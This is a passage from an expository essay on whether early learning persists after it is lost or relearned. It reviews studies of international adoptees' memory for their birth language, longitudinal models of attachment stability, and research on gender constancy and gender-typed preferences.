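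The Korean words for "daughter", "moon" and "mask" begin with three different consonants, all roughly like a *t*. Dutch has only one such sound, so Dutch listeners find the three hard to tell apart. Everyone did 13 sessions on a laptop, at home or at work, over ten to twelve days. They heard invented Korean words and chose which of the three consonants each began with, and the computer told them whether they were right. Afterwards they tried to guess the meanings of ten Korean nursery words, and the adoptees did no better than the others.

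Choi and colleagues' figures show how often each group chose the right consonant. Guessing would be right 33% of the time. The lessons used only the *t* sounds, but the tests also included *p* and *k*, for which Korean makes the same three-way distinction.

| | Before training | Midway | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sounds like *t* (trained)** | | | |
| Adoptees | 38.5% | 50.6% | 53.4% |
| Dutch controls | 38.3% | 43.7% | 49.7% |
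| **Sounds like *p* (untrained)** | | | |
| Adoptees | 39.9% | 45.6% | 49.5% |
| Dutch controls | 39.6% | 41.2% | 46.2% |
| **Sounds like *k* (untrained)** | | | |
| Adoptees | 39.1% | 46.7% | 49.8% |
| Dutch controls | 37.2% | 38.4% | 44.9% |

On its own, the test before training gave no sign that the adoptees had kept anything. By the midway test, they had gained 12 percentage points on the trained sounds, against 5 for the controls, and were already doing slightly better than the controls did at the end. By Ebbinghaus's measure, they had saved roughly half of the training.

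The gap then narrowed, as it should if the adoptees had a head start in learning but could not reach a higher final level. Consistent with this, *Early childhood language memory in the speech perception of international adoptees*, by Oh, Au and Jun, compared 12 adoptees with 13 other beginners in the second week of a college Korean course and found that the adoptees were better at identifying Korean sounds. Choi and colleagues report that a study of students about two years into learning Korean found no such difference. So a researcher can miss the trace of the birth language by testing before any retraining or long after it has started.

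### What the adoptees brought to the lessons

As with the infant rats, these savings might come from a better learner rather than a stored trace, since people who switch languages as babies may become better at learning new speech sounds. *Phonetic learning is not enhanced by sequential exposure* reports an experiment that tested this by training adult Korean adoptees and matched Dutch people to identify a Japanese distinction between long and short sounds, which the adoptees had never learned. The two groups did equally well before, during and after training. The adoptees' advantage therefore seems specific to Korean and seems to come from something they stored about that language.

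This result also helps address ancestry, which stays with a child and could act as a common source. An inherited gift for hearing speech sounds in general should have shown up with the Japanese sounds too, and it is hard to believe that children inherit a gift for these Korean consonants alone.

The adoptees might also have tried harder at Korean because it was their birth language, and that effort could have helped them learn quickly even if they remembered none of it. When the researchers asked people why they had volunteered, both groups mostly said they were curious or wanted to help research, but this does not rule out extra effort by the adoptees. Still, it would be odd for extra effort to make no difference at the first test and then help so much by the second.

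The age of adoption made no difference to the size of the advantage. Fourteen of the adoptees had left Korea at between three and five months, before they could speak. The rest had left at 17 months or older, and a few of them were probably already speaking in sentences. The early group was also younger and nearly all female, and young people and women did better at the task. When Choi and colleagues compared only the younger half of each sample, the adoptees still improved by 10 points by the midway test, against less than 2 for the non-adoptees. Among women alone, the gain was 8 points against 2, but this difference was not significant when the analysis treated people as the unit.

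A few months of hearing Korean left a trace in the adoptees that was still there about 28 years later. It seems fairly abstract, because they also did better on the untrained *p* and *k* sounds. If they had kept only memories of the particular words they had heard, those who heard Korean for more months should have done better, but they did not.

Evidence that the advantage carries over to speech is weaker. Choi and colleagues recorded the same people repeating Korean syllables at the start and end of the training, which did not teach pronunciation, and played the recordings to 60 Koreans. Half identified the consonants and half rated their quality. The listeners heard little difference between the groups at the start, but at the end they identified the adoptees' consonants more accurately and rated them higher. The difference was clear in an analysis of whether the result would generalize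 to other listeners, but not significant in an analysis of whether it would generalize to other adoptees, because people within each group varied so much. *Phonological Feature Abstraction Before 6 Months*, an infant study from 2025, builds on these findings and describes the speaking advantage more firmly than the second analysis allows.

The perception result has held up better. Zhou, Broersma and Cutler (2021), in *Asymmetric memory for birth language perception versus production in young international adoptees*, trained 46 children whom Dutch families had adopted from China and 47 other Dutch children, all aged four to ten. At first, both groups were equally poor at telling Chinese sounds apart. Over two weeks of training, only the adoptees improved significantly. Unlike the Korean adults, they also imitated the sounds better than the comparison group before training as well as after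 it. Far fewer years had passed since their adoption, which may be why more of their knowledge was still usable.

### Traces that show without a lesson

Retraining always leaves some doubt about what the lessons added. Norrman, Bylund and Thierry (2021), in *Irreversible specialization for speech perception in early international adoptees*, looked for a trace of the birth language without retraining anyone. They studied 19 adults who had moved from China to Sweden at an average age of 18 months and could no longer speak Chinese. The participants watched a silent comedy while syllables played in their ears. Most of the syllables were alike, but occasionally one differed in its Chinese tone or its Swedish vowel. The brain responds automatically to such a change, so the results didn't depend on how hard the participants tried.

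Chinese speakers' brains responded more strongly to the change of tone than to the change of vowel, by 1.09 standard deviations. The adoptees' brains still showed the same pattern more than fifteen years after they had left China, with a difference of 0.64. In Swedes who had never learned Chinese, the difference was 0.22, too small to distinguish from chance. An inherited sensitivity to pitch could contribute to the adoptees' result, because they shared their ancestry with the Chinese speakers but not with the Swedes. Chinese-born people who grew up from birth with another language would be a useful comparison.

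The adoptees also showed brain activity that Norrman and his colleagues interpret as suppressing the old sound system. If they are right, the Chinese sound system persisted alongside the Swedish one rather than being overwritten.

A forgotten language may still affect ordinary life, unlike the mouse memories that only a laser could bring out. *First language interference without bilingualism* examines how Chinese adoptees who speak only Swedish pronounce Swedish vowels, and concludes that their early specialisation for Chinese still affects their speech. In Martin and Deutscher's terms, the old state is still operative, although it is now helping to produce Swedish.

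*The hidden architecture of forgotten first languages in the human brain* (Petrova, 2026) describes a Communications Biology study of adults who heard a tonal language as babies and stopped hearing it before they were two. Their brain wiring resembled that of native speakers. This extends the earlier findings from brain activity to brain structure, but it doesn't replicate the savings experiment, and the resemblance again raises the question of whether ancestry explains it. The study also doesn't show whether the wiring would help anyone learn Chinese words.

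### How complete was the withdrawal?

The taste and language studies share four features. Early exposure gives the child something to keep, and withdrawing the source removes the chance to relearn it. Testing late leaves time for forgetting, and a comparison group that never had the exposure shows how people would do without it. The comparison group matters most when the test itself teaches the participants, as the 13 sessions of Korean did.

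Withdrawal is the feature most likely to fail, because few sources disappear altogether. Sixteen of the 29 Korean adoptees had been back to Korea, for between nine and 28 days in all, so the researchers chose controls about half of whom had been there too. Some of the adoptees in Sweden had a little teaching in Chinese at the start of school. The problem was worst for Chang and colleagues, because six of their nine adoptees had studied Mandarin or otherwise been exposed to it since adoption. They doubt that this explains the adoptees' better perception of pitch. But the adoptees who did best on a test of Mandarin were also by far the best at telling spoken tones apart, so some of what looks like a trace of the birth language may be new learning.

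Participants had eaten vanilla for decades between the early exposure and the late test, so the source was hardly withdrawn. Hydrolysed formula and Korean consonants are better cases because most people in Germany or the Netherlands never encounter either by accident. Worms, like most things children care about, are closer to vanilla because people keep encountering them. A study of values would have to find the unusual child for whom the teaching really stopped.

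The language studies also come a little nearer than the rat experiments to a change of concepts. A Dutch speaker has one category where a Korean speaker has three, so the adoptees grew up with a sound system that lacked the distinction they had learned as babies. They kept a trace of it that they could not use until somebody taught them again. The trace helped them relearn the consonants, so the ability they regained was partly kept and partly new. The same may be true of a woman's old value if she returns to it after a few words from a stranger, while her friends need a year of persuading.

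## Attachment security: what the pattern of correlations over time can show

Most children are never separated from the people who first taught them as completely as the Korean adoptees were. They go on living with the same parents, so researchers can only measure them several times and see how the scores are related. The best-developed attempt to use such scores to tell whether an early state lasted or was replaced comes from research on attachment, the bond between a small child and the people who look after her.

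John Bowlby, the British psychiatrist who founded attachment theory, thought that a child forms a working model of her carers, made up of expectations about whether they will come when she needs them. A secure child expects comfort and so feels free to explore. Security is partly an expectation, so it isn't purely a value, but it affects whom a person turns to, how close she wants to be and what she feels when someone leaves. Researchers have followed the same people from infancy to about thirty.

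### Measuring security at one and at thirty

The usual test for infants is the Strange Situation. A baby of about a year old plays in an unfamiliar room while her parent leaves for a few minutes and comes back. Secure babies go to the parent for comfort and then return to their toys. Avoidant babies look away or carry on playing, and resistant ones cling to the parent while pushing angrily against her. Babies whose behaviour follows no clear strategy are classed as disorganised. *Security in Infancy, Childhood, and Adulthood* explains that the result describes the baby's relationship with one parent, so a baby can be secure with her mother and insecure with her father.

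To assess attachment in adults, researchers use the Adult Attachment Interview, which Mary Main and her students Carol George and Nancy Kaplan developed in the early 1980s. According to *Trauma and loss in the Adult Attachment Interview*, the interviewer begins by asking people to describe their early relationship with their parents and to choose five adjectives for each parent, and also asks about separations, rejections and losses. Coders judge mainly how people talk, so someone who describes a hard childhood in a consistent and balanced way can count as secure. In the classification that *Practitioner Review* describes, dismissing people idealise or belittle their parents, while preoccupied people are still angry at their parents or entangled with them.

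Other researchers use questionnaires about close relationships, with separate scores for anxiety about being abandoned and avoidance of intimacy. Jones, Fraley and colleagues (2018) point out in *Stability of Attachment Style in Adolescence* that the interview and the questionnaires are only weakly correlated.

*A Lifespan Development Theory of Insecure Attachment and Internalizing Symptoms* treats the interview as a counterpart to the infant test, with secure adults exploring their memories as freely as secure babies explore a room. A study running from infancy to adulthood therefore compares how a baby greets her mother with how, as an adult, she describes her mother. If the two are weakly related, her security may have changed, or the tests may measure different things.

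### Kept or overwritten

*Attachment Stability From Infancy to Adulthood* (Fraley, 2002) describes two views of what happens to the early working model. In the prototype view, representations of first relationships persist and influence people throughout life. In the revisionist view, new experiences modify those representations, so adult security may or may not resemble early security.

Both views allow people to change. On the prototype view, Nora's care for worms may weaken at eleven, when her friends find worms disgusting, but what she learned at five still affects her and tends to restore that care. On the revisionist view, each year changes a little of what the previous years left. By thirty-five, so much has changed that we can infer almost nothing about her from her care at five.

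The prototype model describes a form of persistence. The revisionist model matches relearning less closely, because the early state still has some influence for a while and whatever replaces it need not resemble it. If adults still resembled the children they had been, a revisionist would have to explain the resemblance some other way, such as by a common source of both states.

Jones and his colleagues describe the prototype as a set of wordless representations, habits of processing information, ways of behaving and bodily responses formed in the child's first relationships. Such a prototype might avoid an ontological crisis. If the infant never stored her trust in terms of concepts, she would not need to translate it when her concepts changed.

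### Two curves through one point

The two models predict different patterns of correlation. Suppose that children differ in security and that a fraction b of each child's difference from the average carries over to the next year, while chance supplies the rest. A child who is one point above average this year should then be b points above it next year and b × b points above it the year after. If the overall spread of scores stays the same, the correlation between two measurements k years apart is

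r = bᵏ

Unless b is exactly 1, this tends to zero as the years pass.

Now suppose that each score has two parts. One part never changes, and it accounts for a share c of the variance, the usual measure of how much people differ. The other part accounts for the remaining 1 − c and carries over from year to year as before. The constant part contributes c to the correlation at every interval, and the changing part contributes less and less:

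r = c + (1 − c)bᵏ

This correlation also falls at first, but it levels off at c.

A study that measures children twice, five years apart, might find a correlation of .45. A model with no constant fits this result if b = .852, and a model with a constant share of .40 fits it equally well if b = .608.

| Years between measurements | No constant, b = .852 | Constant share .40, b = .608 |
|---|---|---|
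| 2 | .73 | .62 |
| 5 | .45 | .45 |
| 10 | .20 | .40 |
| 20 | .04 | .40 |

The models give the same correlation at five years but very different ones at twenty. Any constant share from zero to .45 would fit the five-year result with a suitable value of b, so two measurements cannot decide between the models, however many children take part. Fraley and Roberts (2005), in *Patterns of Continuity*, conclude that researchers need at least three measurements, and preferably many more. The third also has to be taken at a time when the models' curves have separated.

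Measurement error also lowers the correlation between two occasions. The observed correlation equals the true one multiplied by the test's reliability, which is the share of variance in its scores that reflects real differences. A trait that never changed would show a correlation of .70 on a test with a reliability of .70. Bohn, Holtmann and colleagues (2021) warn in *Analyzing Stability and Change in Dyadic Attachment* that a low correlation can therefore come from a changeable trait, a poor test or both.

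### Neuroticism from one to thirty

Personality research offers many more repeated measurements than attachment research. Fraley and Roberts took 3,218 correlations from 124 longitudinal samples, totalling 50,207 people, and arranged them by the two ages each one linked. The five broad traits psychologists commonly use to describe personality gave very similar results, so Fraley and Roberts printed those for neuroticism, a tendency to worry and become upset. The correlations fell quickly over short intervals and then levelled off at about .20 to .30.

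The correlations for one-year-olds don't fit a simple decay. Neuroticism at age one correlated .30 with neuroticism at two, .14 at six, .12 at fifteen and .18 at twenty. If only yearly carry-over were at work, a correlation of .30 after one year would fall to .09 after two years and almost to zero by age six. Allowing for measurement error makes little difference.

The evidence for the longest intervals is thin, though. Only seven of the printed correlations link security at age seven or younger with security at eighteen or older, and they range from −.23 to .36. No study had linked security at age eight with security at age thirty.

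Fraley and Roberts also fitted a model in which chance events change people unpredictably, and people and their surroundings shape each other. The model also includes a constant that acts on each person every year, so that each person fluctuates around their own level and tends to return to it. After correcting the correlations for measurement error, Fraley and Roberts calculated the typical gap between the model's predictions and the studies' findings.

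| Model | Typical gap |
|---|---|
| All three ingredients | .186 |
| Without the constant | .250 |
| Without the two-way influence of people and surroundings | .212 |
| Without chance | .477 |

The constant improves the fit, but the full model also had one more adjustable number than the version without it, which could only improve the fit. A typical gap of .186 is also large compared with the height of the plateau. The strongest evidence for a constant is the shape of the curve, because the model without one predicts a continuing fall that the data don't show. The full model's advantage over the one without chance is less interesting, since without chance every correlation would stay at 1.

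### From the cradle to the interview

Fraley's own meta-analysis of attachment studies found moderate stability over the first 19 years of life, and the prototype model fitted the pattern best. A later meta-analysis pooled 127 papers covering 21,072 attachments, measured at intervals from half a month to 29 years. Its results look more like the decline toward zero that the revisionist model predicts. The average correlation was .39, but it was higher over intervals of less than two years than over intervals of more than five, and there was no significant stability beyond fifteen years.

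That reading may be wrong, because a correlation that isn't significant need not be zero. In a sample of 50 people, a correlation must reach about .28 to be significant by the usual standard, so a plateau at .20 would often go undetected. Pooling studies helps only if enough of them last that long.

Longer studies are also more likely to change tests. A study that follows people for more than fifteen years into early adulthood will usually start with a baby's behaviour and end with an interview or questionnaire, whereas a two-year study can use the same test both times. The meta-analysis found higher correlations when researchers tested people after infancy with measures of how they represent relationships. Some of the apparent decay may therefore come from changing tests.

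Attachment security was more stable in ordinary middle-class samples than among children at risk, where secure children often became insecure and insecure children mostly stayed insecure. A set of long-term studies with many troubled families will therefore give a lower correlation than a set with few, even if the same process is at work in both.

*Attachment security in infancy and early adulthood* (2000), a small twenty-year study, illustrates how far individual results can depart from the average. Researchers traced 50 of 60 middle-class people who had taken the Strange Situation at twelve months, and interviewed them without knowing their infant classifications. Of these, 72% fell into the same class, secure or insecure, at both ages. The reported kappa of .44, a measure of agreement that allows for chance, implies that chance alone would have matched about half. Change was more common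 where the mother had reported events such as a divorce, a parent's death or a serious illness. In that group 44% changed class, compared with 22% of the others.

That is a surprisingly close match after twenty years. *Early childhood attachment stability and change*, a meta-analysis restricted to methods based on the Strange Situation, found a correlation of only .28 for security within early childhood. Neither the prototype model nor the revisionist model predicts that security in infancy will correlate more strongly with security at age twenty than with security at age four. The close match is more likely due to chance in a small sample, and perhaps also to publication bias, since the same meta-analysis found signs that significant results were more likely to be published.

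Another long study measured attachment in a high-risk sample in infancy, late adolescence and adulthood. Some people were secure or insecure throughout, but others were secure as infants, insecure in late adolescence and secure again as adults. If the study had measured this last group only in infancy and adulthood, they would have counted as stable. They resemble the Nora who walks over worms at eleven and rescues them later. Their early security may have gone unused and returned, or they may have acquired it afresh from a good friend or husband. The changes were associated with stresses and supports in their lives, but that fits either explanation, since support might revive their early trust or help them learn to trust again.

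*A Prospective Longitudinal Study of the Associations Between Childhood and Adolescent Interpersonal Experiences* (Dugan, Kunkel and colleagues, 2025) used a much larger sample of 705 people, with data from infancy to about age thirty. According to the University of Minnesota, the data come from an American project that gathered information on relationships at many points during those years. The researchers related the quality of people's relationships in childhood and adolescence to their attachment as adults. This helps identify which early experiences matter. But a link between warm care at three and security at thirty would not show that the child's security lasted, because the mother may have stayed warm for all twenty-seven years.

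Infant security seems to predict later life only modestly. *The Predictive Validity of the Strange Situation Procedure* (Nivison, Caldo and colleagues, 2023) cites meta-analyses in which early attachment security correlated .19 with getting on well with other children and −.07 with internalising symptoms such as anxiety.

### Five years of teenagers

Some studies avoid changing the measure by repeating the same test at regular intervals. Jones and his colleagues gave adolescents near Washington the same questionnaire every year from about age fourteen to eighteen, and 176 took part in the first of the five waves. The prototype model fitted significantly better than the revisionist model for both avoidance and anxiety. *An empirical test of prototype and revisionist models of attachment stability* (2021) reports the same result from a six-year Belgian study, which tested 157 children five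 times from about age eleven. That study used both a questionnaire and scored narratives, and the prototype model fitted both, so the result doesn't seem to come just from the way children answer questionnaires.

Vicary, Fraley and colleagues (2011), in *Patterns of Stability in Adult Attachment*, found a stable factor in adults too. They measured one group daily for a month and another weekly for a year, and the broad personality traits did not explain the factor. *Developmental processes across the first two years of parenthood* found that the prototype model also better fitted data from 162 first-time mothers, many of them short of money.

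The American teenagers' correlations are less decisive than the test of the models suggests. Avoidance in the first year correlated .60, .47, .38 and .31 with avoidance in the next four years, so the correlation was still falling at the end. A revisionist model that ignores measurement error has to predict .60, .36, .22 and .13, which is plainly too steep. Adding a constant corrects this, but so would allowing for measurement error. Bohn and her colleagues noted that the earlier tests on adolescents and young adults had analysed the observed scores without separating error from real change.

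A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. The table averages the published correlations over all pairs of years the same distance apart and compares them with the curve r = ρbᵏ, which includes measurement error but no constant term. Here ρ is the reliability, b is the yearly carry-over, and k is the number of years between measurements. For avoidance, ρ is .75 and b is .80. For anxiety, ρ is .63 and b is .88. The short questionnaire's own reliability ranged from .63 to .76.

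| Years apart | Avoidance, observed | Avoidance, no constant | Anxiety, observed | Anxiety, no constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .60 | .60 | .55 | .55 |
| 2 | .49 | .48 | .43 | .49 |
| 3 | .40 | .38 | .43 | .43 |
| 4 | .31 | .31 | .38 | .38 |

A curve with two adjustable numbers can easily match four averages, and this comparison is no substitute for fitting both models properly. But it suggests that the teenagers' results are compatible with a slow decay to zero. If the avoidance curve continued, it would fall to about .08 after ten years.

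The parents in the same study provide better evidence for a constant. The mothers' avoidance in the first year correlated .72, .69, .74 and .71 with their avoidance in the next four years, so the correlation barely changed as the gap grew. Jones and his colleagues take the parents' greater stability as support for the prototype model, which predicts that stability rises with age. However, the parents also filled in a longer and more reliable questionnaire, although further analyses suggested that this didn't change the conclusion. Adults also tend to have more settled lives, which could explain some of the difference.

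Bohn and colleagues separated measurement error from change. They questioned 574 young Germans four times in the year after they left school, asking each about the relationship with one parent. Earlier differences between them predicted more than 60% of the real differences at later occasions. The effects of situations also built up over time in the young people, though not in their parents. Attachment therefore seems to have both a stable part and a changing part, at least over a year.

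Jones and his colleagues say that support for the prototype model shows a constant source of differences during the period studied, but this leaves open when the source began. A source that is constant between ages fourteen and eighteen could have begun at age one, or at thirteen when the family moved house. In a thirty-day study, almost anything that lasts a month, such as a bad marriage, could be the constant source.

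### When the family is the constant

Even a plateau in the correlations from infancy to old age would not show that security had lasted rather than being learned again. In the main version of Fraley and Roberts's model, a constant factor acts on the person, but they found that a constant factor acting on her surroundings leads to the same predictions. The curve can therefore be the same whether a child carries something with her or lives for years with people who don't change.

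The most extreme form of relearning shows why. Suppose that every New Year's Eve a group of children forget everything they have learned about caring for worms, and their families teach them again over the following year. Some families are always keen and others always indifferent. These differences account for 40% of the variance in the children's care, and chance accounts for the rest. Nothing carries over inside the children, so b = 0, and the second formula gives a correlation of .40 after one year, ten years or thirty. The correlations therefore form a perfect plateau even though the children have kept nothing they learned.

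Genes could play the same part as the families here. So could a neighbourhood or a religion.

The results on divorce and conflict hint that part of what keeps attachment stable lies outside the child, but they are hard to interpret. In the American study, avoidance was less stable among adolescents in families with more conflict, and anxiety was less stable among those whose parents had separated. In the Belgian study, by contrast, divorce and parent-child conflict strengthened the influence of the prototype. Both samples were small, and Jones and his colleagues described their own analysis as exploratory, so chance may explain the contradiction.

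But it may also depend on the kind of conflict. A sudden divorce disrupts a child's surroundings and should weaken any constant influence they have. Years of quarrelling are a constant influence and could keep an insecure child insecure, as the pooled results for children at risk suggest. If the prototype were entirely left over from infancy, it is less clear why conflict at twelve should strengthen it. The researchers who followed the high-risk sample also thought that continuity might reflect a stable social context as much as an early working model.

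The yearly carry-over b is also an unreliable measure of what someone has stored. In the model that Fraley and Roberts tested, people and their surroundings influence each other. For example, a sociable girl makes outgoing friends, who keep her sociable. When Fraley and Roberts removed this mutual influence from the model, the predicted correlations fell much faster.

Nora's care for worms might likewise lead her to join a wildlife club at eight, and the club might keep her caring until she grows up. The correlation would be the same whether the club only reminded her to care or taught her from scratch after she had forgotten.

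### Keeping one's place

The second difficulty is that these correlations measure rank-order stability, which is whether people keep their places relative to one another. Even if researchers could measure every influence on a child, the correlations could not show whether people had kept their earlier attachment security.

In one hypothetical village, all the five-year-olds care equally about worms, and thirty years later they still do because each has kept the value. Their scores differ only through measurement error, so the correlation between the two ages is about zero. In a second village, every child loses the value at ten and learns it again at sixteen from their father, whose own interest in worms is the same as when he first taught it. The children end up in nearly the same order as before, so the correlation is high. Treating correlation as a sign of persistence would therefore give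 the wrong answer in both villages.

Rank order also doesn't show changes that everyone shares. If each child in a third village came to care exactly half as much as before, the correlation would still be 1.

In a village where people differ, the correlation can be low even if persistence is complete. Suppose that every woman still has all of her childhood care at thirty-five, but that later experience has raised or lowered her total by an amount unrelated to how much she cared as a child. If these later effects have three times the variance of the original differences, the correlation between care at five and care at thirty-five is 1/√(1 + 3), or .50. If they have 24 times the variance, it is .20. Each woman's care at five still contributes as much to her present care as it ever did, but it accounts for little of the difference between her and her neighbours.

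Attachment researchers generally believe that nearly all children form a bond with someone who looks after them, and they know that they are measuring differences in how secure that bond is. A correlation of .39 describes how secure children are relative to one another. It hardly reflects the love that almost every child has for a parent, and that many still have at fifty with a very different idea of who that parent is.

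## Gender-typed preferences before and after children grasp that gender is constant

The attachment studies followed people for up to thirty years but did not record when each child's concepts changed. Psychologists who study gender have measured both gender-typed preferences and the understanding that gender is constant, sometimes in the same children.

Suppose Nora's little brother, at four, loves toy trucks and won't let her paint his nails because he thinks nail polish might turn him into a girl. By eight, he knows he will be a boy whatever he wears. He still loves trucks and may still refuse the nail polish, but he no longer has his original reason for refusing it. His love of trucks may never have depended on what he thought a boy was.

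### What children have to understand

Gender constancy is the understanding that a person's gender stays the same over time and whatever the person wears or does. Lawrence Kohlberg made it central to a theory he published in 1966. *The Role of Gender Constancy in Early Gender Development* (Ruble, Taylor and colleagues, 2007) describes three stages. Children first learn to tell who is a boy and who is a girl (identity). They then learn that a girl will grow up to be a woman (stability). Finally, they understand that a boy in a dress and a long wig is still a boy (consistency).

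To test stability, a researcher may ask a girl whether she will be a man or a woman when she grows up. Ruble and her colleagues also showed children a drawing of, say, a man with freckles and asked whether he had looked like a boy without freckles or a girl with freckles as a child. To test consistency, they showed children a photograph of a boy and some girls' clothes, and asked whether he would really be a boy or a girl if he put the clothes on.

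Young children often give the right answer to this last question without understanding it. On the standard questions, three-year-olds scored highest, and scores dipped between four and six. When asked to explain, a child might say only that the boy still had a boy's face. Ruble and colleagues therefore counted an answer to these questions only if the explanation was also right, and they also asked children directly about turning into the other sex. Scores then rose with age. Someone who relied on the answers alone could date a child's conceptual change to age three when it happened at six.

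Nearly all the children understood stability by five, but those aged five to seven still averaged only 5.6 out of 11 for consistency. The change takes years, and children seem to revise their concept of gender as well as learn a new fact. A child who thinks that a dress can turn a boy into a girl must use "girl" to mean something like a person who looks and behaves in a certain way. This change is smaller than Nora's, though, because the old and new concepts apply to almost the same people.

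### Preferences that come first

Kohlberg thought that children seek out and follow gender norms because they have understood that their own gender is permanent. He wrote that gender could organise their attitudes only once they were "categorically certain of its unchangeability". On this view, children should understand that gender is constant before they develop gender-typed preferences, which are preferences more common in one sex than the other.

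Toy preferences appear long before children grasp that gender is constant. *What do measures of gender identity tell us about gender identity over time?*, a review of longitudinal studies, describes one study that found steady differences in what babies looked at from three to 18 months, and another in which preferences at six months predicted those at four years. In *Changes in thinking about early sex role development*, Fagot (1985) tested 180 children aged 18 to 54 months. The children went through Kohlberg's stages of gender understanding in the order he predicted, but their stage was unrelated to how gender-typed their behaviour was.

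Some psychologists have kept Kohlberg's idea that children teach themselves gender norms, but now credit a simpler concept than gender constancy. For *The Acquisition of Gender Labels in Infancy* (2009), Zosuls and her colleagues used parents' diaries to find out when toddlers began to use words such as "boy" and "lady", and filmed them playing at 17 and 21 months. The toddlers who used these words were more likely to increase their gender-typed play. However, the children's play already showed modest sex differences at 17 months. *Patterns of Gender Development* (Martin and Ruble, 2009) reports that only a quarter of them used such words at that age. An earlier study of 43 toddlers, *Gender labeling and the adoption of gender role behaviors*, found that those who could tell pictures of boys from pictures of girls played more with their own sex, but did not choose more gender-typed toys.

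Martin and Ruble think the diary study supports the self-teaching view, while critics such as Kay Bussey and Albert Bandura argue that understanding cannot explain behaviour that precedes it. Learning the words might strengthen a preference without having started it. Both sides accept that children have toy preferences by the age of two, so our question does not depend on which side is right. That age is well before children understand gender consistency, so we can ask what happens to the preferences when that understanding comes.

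### From two and a half to thirteen

The largest longitudinal evidence comes from families in and around Bristol, in the Avon Longitudinal Study of Parents and Children, which enrolled pregnant women in the early 1990s. For *Developmental Trajectories of Sex-Typed Behavior in Boys and Girls* (2008), Golombok, Rust and colleagues used questionnaires about 2,726 boys and 2,775 girls. When the children were two and a half, three and a half, and five, their main carers reported how often the children played with certain toys, took part in certain activities and showed certain characteristics. At eight, the children answered a modified version themselves. The children who were most gender-typed at two and a half were still the most gender-typed at eight. Between those ages, most of them must have come to understand gender stability, and many gender consistency.

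In *Continuity in Sex-Typed Behavior from Preschool to Adolescence* (2011), Golombok and colleagues followed up some of these children at thirteen. They selected the boys and girls with the most masculine and most feminine scores at three and a half, plus a random sample of the rest. Of those selected, 377 (55%) took part. The table gives their average scores, with the possible range in brackets.

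| | Most masculine at 3½ | Picked at random | Most feminine at 3½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Girls at 13** | | | |
| Feeling like other girls (6–24) | 16.8 | 18.3 | 19.5 |
| Confidence in male-typed activities (8–32) | 21.8 | 20.1 | 20.0 |
| Confidence in female-typed activities (8–32) | 22.5 | 23.6 | 25.1 |
| **Boys at 13** | | | |
| Feeling like other boys (6–24) | 19.1 | 18.8 | 17.4 |
| Confidence in male-typed activities (8–32) | 25.2 | 24.4 | 23.0 |
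| Confidence in female-typed activities (8–32) | 18.3 | 17.9 | 18.7 |

Where an extreme group differed reliably from the randomly chosen children of the same sex, the gap was about 0.4 of a standard deviation, so the connection is weak. If we paired girls from the most masculine group with randomly chosen girls, the girl from the masculine group would feel less like other girls in about 61 out of 100 pairs.

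The measures also changed. Parents reported what their children did at three and a half, but at thirteen the children reported how they felt and how good they thought they were at things like building model planes. Those skill ratings don't directly measure preference, since a girl can be good at something she no longer enjoys. Kung (2021), in *Preschool Gender-Typed Play Behavior Predicts Adolescent Gender-Typed Occupational Interests*, came closer to measuring preferences at the later age. Using the same Bristol study, he found that play at three and a half was related to the kinds of job that appealed to the children at thirteen.

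Like the attachment correlations, these results describe rank-order stability, here among children of the same sex. They don't measure the average difference between boys and girls, which is most of what people mean by gender-typed preferences. Even the boys who had been most feminine at three and a half were more confident in male-typed activities at thirteen than the girls who had been most masculine.

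The Bristol researchers did not report testing whether the children understood that gender is constant. Their results show that differences between children lasted through the years when this understanding normally develops, but not what happened to any child's preferences as it developed.

### Rules about nail polish

In a cross-sectional study, Ruble and colleagues measured gender constancy in 94 American children aged three to seven. They also asked the boys whether it was wrong for boys to wear nail polish, whether they would want to be friends with a boy who did, and whether they feared that wearing it would turn them into girls. They asked the girls similar questions about shaving their heads. These questions measured how rigid the children's beliefs about gender norms were, not which toys they liked.

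Older children were generally less rigid, and their understanding of gender consistency seemed to account for much of the difference. Among children of the same age, those who understood consistency better were less afraid of changing sex and less likely to think it wrong to break gender norms. Once the researchers controlled for this understanding, age was no longer related to the fear. These results fit a reading of Kohlberg suggested by the psychologist Aletha Huston, that children can relax about gender norms once they know that breaking them won't change who they are. They contradict another reading, on which children who know that their gender is permanent should follow its norms more strictly.

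The result can also be read as a goal surviving a change in how the child understands gender. Nora's brother wants to be a boy, and at four he thinks that this requires bare nails. When he learns that it doesn't, he can drop that rule and still want to be a boy. The averages fit this reading, since the older children were less rigid than the younger ones but valued their own gender just as much, at .79 on a scale from 0 to 1 in both groups.

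But the older and younger children were different people, and equal averages could hide much individual change. The researchers also tested each child only once, so they could not tell whether understanding or flexibility came first. The pattern was different for stability, as three- and four-year-old girls who understood it better valued being a girl more. Learning that gender lasts might therefore have strengthened that value, even if later learning that clothes don't change gender loosened the girls' rules about it.

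### The pink dress

Halim, Ruble and colleagues (2014), in *Pink Frilly Dresses and the Avoidance of All Things “Girly”*, asked the parents of 76 children aged three to six whether their child had ever insisted on gender-typed clothes. Over half the girls had, usually on dresses and skirts. About a quarter of the boys had, mostly by refusing anything feminine. In a second study, of 267 four-year-olds from poorer African American, Chinese, Dominican and Mexican families in New York, mothers reported strong preferences of this kind in 69% of girls and 56% of boys.

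In the first study, children who understood gender stability better also wore more gender-typed outfits at the time, even after the researchers controlled for age. This fits the idea that the concept shaped the preference, but the preference could also have shaped the concept, or both could reflect how much a child thinks about gender.

The difference between younger and older girls shows a problem with asking about the past. According to their parents, 68% of the three- and four-year-old girls had at some time insisted on feminine clothes, but only 40% of the five- and six-year-olds had. The share of girls who have ever insisted can't fall as the same girls get older, so either the older girls had always been less insistent as a group or, as Halim and colleagues suggest, some of their parents had forgotten. If parents can forget this within two years, we should be careful with what adults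 say they valued at five.

Toy preferences don't seem to follow the same course. *How Large Are Gender Differences in Toy Preferences?*, a meta-analysis of 75 studies, found that sex differences grew steadily with age, mainly because of boys, with no significant rise and fall. Perhaps a four-year-old girl likes dresses because they show her and everyone else that she is a girl, and she needs them less once she no longer thinks her gender depends on them. A truck may simply be fun to push. If so, a preference for trucks is a poor test of whether values survive conceptual change, because learning that gender is constant doesn't affect the reason for liking them.

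### Teaching the concept

A cross-sectional study can only compare children who understand gender constancy with children who don't. An experimenter can teach the concept, and so control which children's understanding changes and when. Arthur, Bigler and Ruble (2009) did this in *An experimental test of the effects of gender constancy on sex typing*. According to a version in the University of Texas repository, the researchers randomly assigned 46 preschoolers to lessons teaching either that biological traits stay the same over time and through changes in appearance, or that such traits can change.

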